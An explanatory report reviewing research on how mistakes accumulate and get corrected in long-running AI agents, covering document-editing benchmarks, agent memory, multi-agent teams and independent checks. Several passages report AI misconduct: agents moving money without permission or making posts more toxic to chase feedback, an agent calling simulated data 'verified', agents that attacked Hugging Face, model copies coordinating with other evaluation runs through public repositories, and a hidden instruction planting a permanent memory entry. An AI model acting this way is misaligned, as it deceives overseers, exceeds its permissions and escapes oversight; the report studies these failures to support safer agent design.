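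## Mistakes that return through documents, memory, other agents and the world

Developers can prevent self-conditioning by starting each task in a new session with an empty context, so that the model doesn't read its earlier answers. But if the next task involves a file that the model edited in the last one, the model will read any mistakes it left there. The ledger agent could start the day with an empty context and still read yesterday's wrong entries in the ledger.

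### Documents that go through many edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up this way. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. They collected real documents for 310 work environments and wrote five to ten editing tasks for each. Every task is reversible. For example, the model is told to split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category, and then, in a second instruction, to merge the files in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers didn't need to write reference answers.

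They chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and ran each edit in a fresh session. They gave the model the instruction, the current files and some related documents it didn't need, but nothing else from earlier sessions. After each round trip, a program compared the content of the result with the original, ignoring formatting. In a recipe, changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it considerably.

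All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss for all 19 was about half. The researchers consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. The models did much better on Python, where 17 of the 19 were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 domains.

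The models made fewer mistakes in Python files, even though they couldn't run code in this experiment and so had no failed tests to alert them to mistakes. The loop and the lack of outside information were the same in every domain, so the frequency of first mistakes can be enough to determine whether a closed-loop deployment stays accurate or deteriorates.

Occasional round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss, and many others were nearly perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Altered content may be harder to notice, since a ledger with a changed amount still has the right number of entries.

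### Why the damage slows down

The scores after ten round trips were higher than the first score raised to the tenth power, which is what they would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share of the remaining content.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
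| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

The models may be repairing some of their earlier damage, but there are other possible explanations for the scores. One is that the scores are averages over very different documents. Suppose three-quarters of the documents survive every edit unharmed, and the rest keep 87.2% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average score is then 96.8 after one round trip and 81.4 after ten, which almost exactly matches Gemini's result without any repair.

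The pattern of large losses fits the explanation that fragile documents break early and the remaining ones are sturdier. In 6.5% of Gemini's runs, the score fell by at least 10 points on the first round trip. If that rate had stayed constant, 49% of runs would have had such a loss by the end, but only 38.1% did. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 78%, but the actual figure was 55.2%.

Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the tasks also repeat. If splitting the ledger always garbles the same entry, a second split does no further harm. Laban and colleagues found that repeating one edit throughout a run caused less damage than alternating between several.

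The score is a third reason for caution, because it measures similarity to the original, not the number of mistakes. Once the butter is wrong, changing it again may not lower the score, and a ruined file can keep some points for the parts that still match. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, scored 11.4 after five round trips and 10.0 after ten. Compounding at the same rate would have brought the second score close to zero.

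Real recovery is unlikely for much of the damage, because a model in a new session has only the current file and can't detect a missing payment unless something else in the file refers to it. In longer runs of 100 edits, damage accumulated more slowly but didn't stop. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, with no sign of levelling off.

Most of the researchers' evidence shows mistakes persisting and adding up, not amplifying, although they describe the errors as compounding. For example, they report that the harm from longer documents compounds, but each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. If every round trip had added the same 0.7-point loss, the total would have been about 7 points. The evidence on irrelevant documents is mixed. Including them lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points at first and 6.3 by the end, but for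 GPT-5.1 the loss grew only from 3.3 points to 6.5.

Some mistakes did cause later ones. In a sample of edits from the worst-scoring round trips, earlier mistakes had made about 8% of the instructions impossible to carry out by removing or changing the content the instructions referred to.

After the paper drew wide attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the paper's limits. Microsoft, which employs all three researchers, calls the benchmark a stress test of long tasks with little human checking. It reports losses of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits for strong models, and under 1% for Python. It says commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification, specialised tools and better coordination of the steps.

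This is plausible, since verification can raise the recovery rate, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help. Tools alone didn't help in the original study. When four GPT models could read and write files and run code, their final scores were about 6 points lower on average. The researchers used a basic setup, and a better one might reverse that result.

The benchmark may also be too lenient, because the models only partially carried out about one in six edits, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. But models have been improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later in March 2026, scored 71.5. Later models may well do better, so the study's lasting value is more in its method than in the exact loss it measured.

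### False notes in an agent's memory

Agents that work on long tasks often save notes, because their context would otherwise fill up. A false note then misleads the agent each time it reads the note.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes this problem in the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a system that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play the game. Every 100 turns, the system replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries further. The agent also kept a list of goals. Sometimes false claims about the game got into both the summaries and the goals, a problem the report calls context poisoning. The agent could then spend a very long time pursuing an impossible goal.

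In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the original game. Memory may not have been the only cause, since the model had learned about the tea in training and could have made the same mistake again with an empty memory. In a second run, the model had instructions to ignore its prior knowledge of the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind.

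A second copy of Gemini reviewed the game every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations. But it read the same context as the player, and the report names it as one source of the agent's fixations. A reviewer that relies on the same false notes is like a ledger agent that checks its entries against its own earlier ones. The game also supplied outside information, through screenshots and data from the console's memory, but that wasn't enough to correct the agent quickly. The report gives only examples, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

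*MemDoctor* (2026) tested an agent that answered questions about long, illustrated dialogues by altering records in its memory. The false records raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The agent kept updating its memory throughout, but 80% of the false records were still there at the end.

Deleting a false record may not solve the problem. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents on 150 cases with a correct, corrupted or missing record. On its measure of task completion, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% without it, only modestly better than with the corrupted one. Deleting the record stops an agent from acting on false information, but the agent still needs the correct record, which it can't always get from its own memory.

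A false belief can also survive the deletion of the note that contained it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Suppose the ledger agent records several hotel bills for a trade fair under marketing and saves the rule that hotel bills are marketing expenses. The next month, it applies the rule to ordinary business trips. An accountant then finds and deletes the rule, but that month's entries remain. When the agent next looks for patterns in its work, it finds many hotel bills under marketing and writes the same rule again.

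To limit this, Wang and colleagues designed an agent that keeps records of its past attempts and their outcomes but no general rules. For each new task, it chooses whether to derive guidance from the records, and it discards any guidance afterwards. They compared this design with others on a simulated household, a web shop and a set of science tasks, using three language models. The success rates below are averages of the nine results for each design.

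| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard design called ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Only rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Records, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Only records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Agents with a memory usually did better than agents without one, but adding rules to the records lowered the agents' performance on average. Reproduced errors are one possible reason. Another is that rules omit details a new task may need. The researchers found that new rules were associated with earlier ones, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction. Their design doesn't fully eliminate the loop, since a record of a misguided attempt can still influence later guidance.

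A record can also become false without anyone making a mistake. In an example from *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), an agent recommended a historical biography to a user whose preference had changed from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. In a sample of 25 wrong recommendations, 16 came from outdated preferences. Even an accurate system therefore needs a way to update its memory when the world changes.

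Mistakes can return after they have been corrected. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes errors that persist, fade and re-emerge over long interactions. *KEEPER* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their memory, and distinguishes false claims that were never corrected from those that return after a correction. It also measures how many true facts survive, because an agent that forgot everything would have no false claims left either.

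Persistence also makes memory attractive to attackers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an instruction hidden in content that Google's Gemini assistant reads could add an entry to its long-term memory. The assistant then reads that entry in later sessions, even unrelated ones. In the two-state model, a permanent entry corresponds to a recovery rate of zero, so one successful attack can affect every later session. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *LLM agents security duality* that persistent context can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

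### Errors in teams of agents

In a team, one agent's mistake can reach the others through messages and shared files. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It covers 260 combinations of team design, model and benchmark, with tasks such as financial analysis, web research and software engineering. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

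| Design | How the agents work together | Error amplification in the paper | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | They work alone, and a program joins their results without checking them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | They debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and they also exchange messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
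| Centralized | A coordinator assigns and checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text that agents produced during a run, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When they compared the share of tasks failed, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents. The average success rates imply a similar increase in failures for independent teams and almost none for the other teams.

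The agents in an independent team never communicate, so the figure also doesn't show that mistakes spread from agent to agent. Their mistakes go straight into the joint result because nobody checks them. The amplification figure alone did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. The ranking of the designs still makes sense, because a coordinator or a debate gives the team a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the final result.

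The effect depended much more on the type of task than these averages suggest. Centralized teams raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralized teams lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Agents that split such a task use up their budget on messages about work that a single agent would do in a few steps.

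Communication between agents reduced some kinds of mistake and worsened others. Centralized teams overlooked facts that had come up earlier much less often than single agents did. Hybrid teams had more numerical errors, because rounding errors passed from one agent to another.

Mistakes can also last longer in a team because no agent takes responsibility for them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model.

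The teams' software usually missed more sepsis patients than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

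Each coder in a team concentrated on one part of the software. Teams ran the complete program on real patient data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. A coder that did discover this was also less likely to try to fix the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of human bystanders to leave an emergency to others. In a statistical analysis across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

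The coders could all run commands in the shared workspace, so they could get the information they needed to recover, but no agent had the task of getting it. Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. The written requirements alone hardly affected how often the agents tested the program, but they seem to have helped a little by making the coders more cautious.

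Uncorrected mistakes account for only part of the gap. The two goals conflict, so a team that detects fewer cases also saves money, and some teams may have given more weight to cost. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker for the news recommender, where diffusion consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Another language model labelled the agents' behaviour with each run's outcome in its input, which could have influenced its labels. All the models tested were versions of Claude.

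### Feedback from the outside world

Outside feedback usually helps an agent recover, but it can also push the agent towards harmful behaviour. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a deployed model uses feedback to get better at an objective, without retraining, and causes harmful side effects in the process.

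"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" describes two ways that feedback can lead a model to cause harm. In the first, the model keeps revising its output. An agent that writes social media posts might look at how popular its earlier posts were and make the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In the second, the model changes its approach after an obstacle. If a payment fails because an account has too little money, the agent might transfer money from another account without permission. A test that asks for a single post or payment would miss both problems, because the harmful behaviour only develops in response to feedback.

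In these examples, the recovery rate depends on what counts as recovery. The agent with the failed payment recovers if recovery means that the payment goes through, but the feedback corrects only what it measures. The same is true of a ledger agent that invents an entry to make the books balance. An assessor who counted only unbalanced books would find a high recovery rate while false entries accumulated.

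More recent incidents also involve feedback between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. One agent justified continuing the attack by citing its peers' actions. If other agents reasoned the same way, each one that joined gave the rest another reason to continue, which would have amplified the attack. A single example can't show how much this contributed.

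The outside world can also connect runs that are supposed to be separate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. They also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Clearing an agent's context and memory between runs would not have removed this feedback channel, because the repositories and accounts remained online.

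## Whether agents notice and undo their mistakes

An agent recovers from a mistake only if four things happen. Suppose the ledger agent has booked a train ticket as furniture. It first needs evidence of the mistake, such as a furniture total far above last month's. It then has to notice the evidence and respond to it, and the response has to correct the entry and every report that used it. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the agent recovers from only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its mistakes.

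Each part also needs its own remedy. A bank statement gives an agent evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't help if the agent overlooks the discrepancy or invents an entry to hide it.

### What happens in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined the records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, which were mostly working on research questions. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as where the fault began, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did next. Claude had to tie each step it named to a specific place in the record.

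The median fault began 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

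Agents responded to their problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run from outside their sample. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then addressed its question to Alex but sent it to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Its observations had twice shown what was wrong, but it neither noticed nor reacted. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed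 the account's name back.

According to Claude's labels, returning the agents to a saved state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the restored agents would have used again. Similarly, if an agent's instructions list train tickets as furniture, a company that restores last week's ledger without correcting them will get the same error again.

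No human checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People had previously marked the step with the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. Some agents also lost the chance to recover. In 16 of the 29 runs by the Magentic-One system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then returned an answer that no agent had written.

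Mistakes can also be hard to notice because evidence of them appears late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, with the decisive error typically at step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place, until another command reported 21 steps later that there was no project there.

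The kind of mistake also changes as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's repeated attempts don't make a task count as longer. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate as tasks grew. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories and agreed well with experts on 40 trial runs, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

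HORIZON includes the accumulation of earlier errors as one of its categories, but the shift towards planning and memory failures may have a simpler explanation. Longer tasks have more constraints to forget and more steps to put in the wrong order, even if no mistake causes another.

Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, showed that agents can get even simple decisions wrong if they have to make enough of them. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had runs that derailed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The models date from early 2025, and these failures don't show how often newer agents derail.

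### Why failures cannot give a recovery rate

A sample of failed runs can't show how often agents recover from mistakes, because most runs in which they recover succeed and are left out of the sample. Suppose 1,000 runs contain one mistake each, agents correct 900 of the mistakes, and each of the other 100 makes its run fail. Someone who examines only the failed runs will find no corrected mistakes, and would also find none if agents had corrected only 100.

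In the study by Wang and colleagues, no response removed the wrong state, but the method made this result almost inevitable. Claude recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully corrected. Agents did correct some mistakes even in these runs. In 11 cases, Claude placed the fault later than the human labels did, usually because the agents had repaired the mistake that people had marked and a different one caused the failure.

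Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs, 71% of which included a recovery from at least one error. Signs of an error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents reacted to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much more attentive the successful agents were. In a failed run, a reaction counted only if it came before the point after which the run never recovered, typically around step 12. The first visible sign of a mistake tended to appear later than that, so many of the failing agents had nothing to react to in time.

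### How often agents recover

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate from ordinary runs of how often agents recover from their errors. The study covers 1,259 successful and failed runs by computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs, and identifies 1,403 errors. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The web records contained no original screenshots, so the labelling may have missed some recoveries there.

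Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks. If every error had the same chance of correction at each step, that median would imply a chance of about 29%, and only about 3% of errors would last longer than ten steps. But 45% of the desktop errors never disappeared. Some must have occurred too near the end of a run to be corrected, but that can hardly explain them all. Agents seem to correct many mistakes almost at once and others hardly ever, so the two-state model's constant recovery rate is misleading here.

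Mistakes accumulate differently when an agent corrects some quickly and never corrects others. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in every 100 steps, corrects half of its mistakes within two steps, and never corrects the rest. The corrected mistakes add only a few wrong steps, but after several hundred steps the agent will probably be off-track because of the uncorrected ones. The average recovery rate doesn't show this, so an assessor needs to know what share of mistakes is permanent.

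Agents succeeded in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error. When they recovered from only some errors, they succeeded in 18.0% of runs, no better than the 20.6% for runs without any recovery.

Recovery has improved between model generations. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap was about as large on tasks where both models made errors. Small models do much worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used a language model to judge runs by Qwen3 8B on two tests of tool use, and found that Qwen3 8B recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps.

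Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error are easy to correct, so an agent that has recovered from one will probably recover from another of the same type.

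### Whether wrong beliefs trap an agent

If agents correct some mistakes at once and others never, errors should come in clusters. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027) compared what agents seemed to believe about a task with its actual state at every step. In a simulated online shop, errors came in longer bursts than independent mistakes would produce. A model with two states and fixed rates, much like the one in this report, explained more of the clustering.

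The paper's more dramatic claims have weaker support. It likens agents to sandpiles, in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of almost any size, and its abstract reports the power-law behaviour characteristic of such systems. But distributions that limit large events fitted the sizes of error bursts in the shop better than a pure power law did. The longest bursts also grew with the length of the run, but this is partly true by definition, because a burst can't outlast its run.

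The evidence that rising pressure causes collapse is also mixed. When the researchers deliberately disrupted a puzzle task, the amount of disruption predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the shop, where pressure arose naturally, the score was 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

Wrong beliefs do not always trap agents. In a simulated household, agents had a 97% chance of leaving an incorrect belief state but also an 82% chance of leaving a successful one, so they were more unstable than stuck. The chat agent that waited for 81 turns showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that persistence varies greatly with the task.

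### Noticing without repairing

Agents notice mistakes much more often when a tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks and had a language model judge whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The six models tested treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Both figures overstate how often the agents noticed the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without one. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference.

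In each of the study's three pairs of related models, one model reasons before it answers. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often overall. The judge saw only what an agent wrote next, so the reasoning models may have noticed some faults without mentioning them. Still, the result shows that an agent can respond to a problem without diagnosing it, and that doing so doesn't necessarily help.

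An agent's own mistakes often look plausible, because the tool does what the agent asked and reports success. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such mistakes from ordinary runs, both successful and failed. In one, an agent handling customer service for a telephone company turned on roaming for the wrong line. The researchers saved the state of the run right after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there, usually with a history that another model had produced.

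Without help, the models corrected about 2% of the mistakes on average. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21%, and in 16% of its runs it also finished the task and met the other requirements, such as telling the customer about the mistake. Most models did no better when the researchers told them that a mistake had occurred, or even which action was wrong. When the researchers described the mistake and gave instructions for repairing it, the average rose to 11% and GPT-6.1-sol's figure to 43%.

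Most of these models therefore needed to know how to respond to a mistake, even when they had evidence of it and a correct diagnosis of where it was. Acknowledging a mistake also didn't guarantee that a model would repair it. With repair instructions, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the mistake in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected it in none.

These figures are low partly because 15 of the mistakes were provably impossible to correct and the researchers had found no way to correct another 57. In the customer-service cases that they had shown could be corrected, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 13 of 18 when given repair instructions. Even when the researchers corrected the mistake before the agent resumed, the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

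An agent can also complete its task without undoing its mistake, so success rates can overstate recovery. *SecondChance* found that 40 of the 84 successful runs in AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, left the original mistake, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six computer-use agents resume their own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the original mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent showed awareness of the problem in more than 44.0% of its runs. Awareness helped little, with an average success rate of 15.6% in runs that showed it and 12.2% in runs that didn't. Many agents identified the problem but left the affected files or data unchanged.

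| Study | Mistakes included | Result without help |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | All errors found in ordinary runs | 54.8% corrected |
| Duan and colleagues, web tasks | All errors found in ordinary runs | 32.8% corrected |
| Li and Cai | All wrong steps by one small model | 18.7% corrected |
| Dokme and colleagues | Selected changes to stored data, mostly made by another model | 21% corrected by the best model, 2% on average |
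| Hu and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes from failed runs | Task completed in at least one of three attempts in at most 25.5% of cases |

The figures differ so much partly because the studies count different mistakes. Duan and colleagues include slips, such as typing into the wrong field, that an agent fixes in its next step. Hu and colleagues start from mistakes that had already ruined a run, which excludes most of the easy ones.

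If mistakes became harder to correct with time, the later restarts in their experiment should have gone worse. GPT-5.5's completion rate varied between about 19% and 26%, with no clear trend as the restart moved from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. This suggests that some mistakes are hard to correct from the start, although fewer and possibly different cases were available for the later restarts, and one weaker agent did worse when restarted later.

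Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 35B on about 8,600 examples that began with an agent's real mistake and ended with the completed task. Like DAgger, this trains the model on states that agents reach. Average awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while a version trained on a similar amount of text from successful runs reached 23.6%. Complete recovery stayed rare, at 4.7% or lower on the model's own failures.

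### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

An agent could review its own work for mistakes, but a model may be a poor judge of what it wrote. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, and that many studies without such feedback had found little or no success.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside. On average, the 14 open models tested corrected errors in their own output 64.5% less often, a gap the paper calls a blind spot. These models don't reason before answering, so the figure may not apply to current agents. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made them more likely to correct it, which suggests that they often had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't begin to use it.

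Comparisons of naturally occurring mistakes are harder to interpret. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed arguments and 44.1% of another model's. But a model's own mistakes come from problems it found hard, so QwQ may have missed them because of that difficulty rather than because they were its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding wrong steps in mathematical proofs when the proofs were Gemini's, apparently because Gemini's mistakes were hard for both models.

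*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations better. It tested six models on questions about medical images and adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

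Labels showing who wrote a text can also bias a model's judgment of it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Without labels, a general preference for their own text disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good text from bad. The models were rating quality rather than searching for errors, but the results suggest that hiding the author is an easy way to improve a model's checking.

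Besides authorship, an answer's plausibility affects whether a model corrects it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) replaced a model's answers with wrong ones of varying plausibility. The model changed 75% of the wrong answers that were hardest to reject and 99% of those unrelated to the question. Models are therefore less likely to correct plausible mistakes, and a model's own mistakes are usually plausible to it.

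*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its work in a new session, where the text looks like someone else's. This may remove the model's bias towards its own output, although the paper doesn't measure that bias directly. But a new session can't supply knowledge that the model lacked when it made the mistake. If the ledger agent's model classifies train tickets as furniture, a new copy of the same model will probably approve the entry.

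### What makes a check independent

Some very long runs have still succeeded. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust, also in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

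In both projects, the agents worked with programs that could reject certain mistakes. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what the agents have already proved. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and developers can test a translated program against the original. Such a check changes all four parts of recovery. The agent gets the evidence at once and can't overlook it, because it can't add the rejected step to the project. A rejected step also leaves nothing to undo. The agent still has to come up with a better attempt, but a failed one only wastes time.

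These successes can't show how well the method works in general, and neither could a sample of failures. Nobody ran the same projects without the checkers, and the agents may have made few mistakes to begin with. In the DELEGATE-52 experiment, models made few mistakes on Python files even though they couldn't run the code.

If a step is wrong with probability e and a check misses a share m of wrong steps, each step has probability e × m of adding an undetected mistake. In 10,000 steps with an error rate of 1%, an agent makes about 100 mistakes, and a check that misses one in five lets 20 through. A second check with the same miss rate reduces that to about 4 if its misses are independent of the first check's, but leaves all 20 if it misses the same mistakes. For a 90% chance of finishing without an undetected mistake, the checks together would have to miss only about one in 1,000 mistakes.

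A check is independent to the extent that the cause of the mistake doesn't also make the check miss it. Wang and colleagues describe several verifiers that lacked this independence. Some approved facts that an agent had made up, and others reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs. Some confirmed a solution to the wrong task because the task description was garbled before it reached the agents.

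For the ledger agent, a useful check would start from the bank statement, not the agent's notes. It would apply the company's own accounting rules, in case the agent has written a false rule into its instructions. It would also compare the report with the company's request, because an accurate report for the wrong month can pass every other test. Using a different model for the check might help catch unusual mistakes, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

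Even a proof checker is independent only in some of these respects. It can't establish whether the formal statement the agents proved is the theorem people had in mind. Someone has to check that separately, which is far less work than checking the whole proof.

Most tasks have no proof checker, so developers often use a second language model to watch for mistakes. According to the labels in the study by Wang and colleagues, an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have detected and reached the fault in 74% of the failed runs. This figure is an assessment based on the records, and the researchers didn't rerun any agents with such a judge.

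Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor, with less encouraging results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of coding runs and predicted whether they could still be saved. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that couldn't be saved when given just the task's name, and still only 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For mistakes in which the agent had ignored a requirement, adding the requirements raised the share caught from 3% to 22%.

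It also tended to flag failures too late, catching fewer than 9% before recovery became impossible. The timing of a check can matter as much as its independence. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 errors step by step, and 14 could still be corrected at the end of the run. For nine others, the researchers could determine exactly when correction became impossible, and it was always at the moment of the mistaken action. Only a check before the action could have prevented lasting damage in those nine cases. A ledger agent can correct a wrong category at the end of the month, but the company has to check a payment before sending it.

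## What tests can show about accumulation

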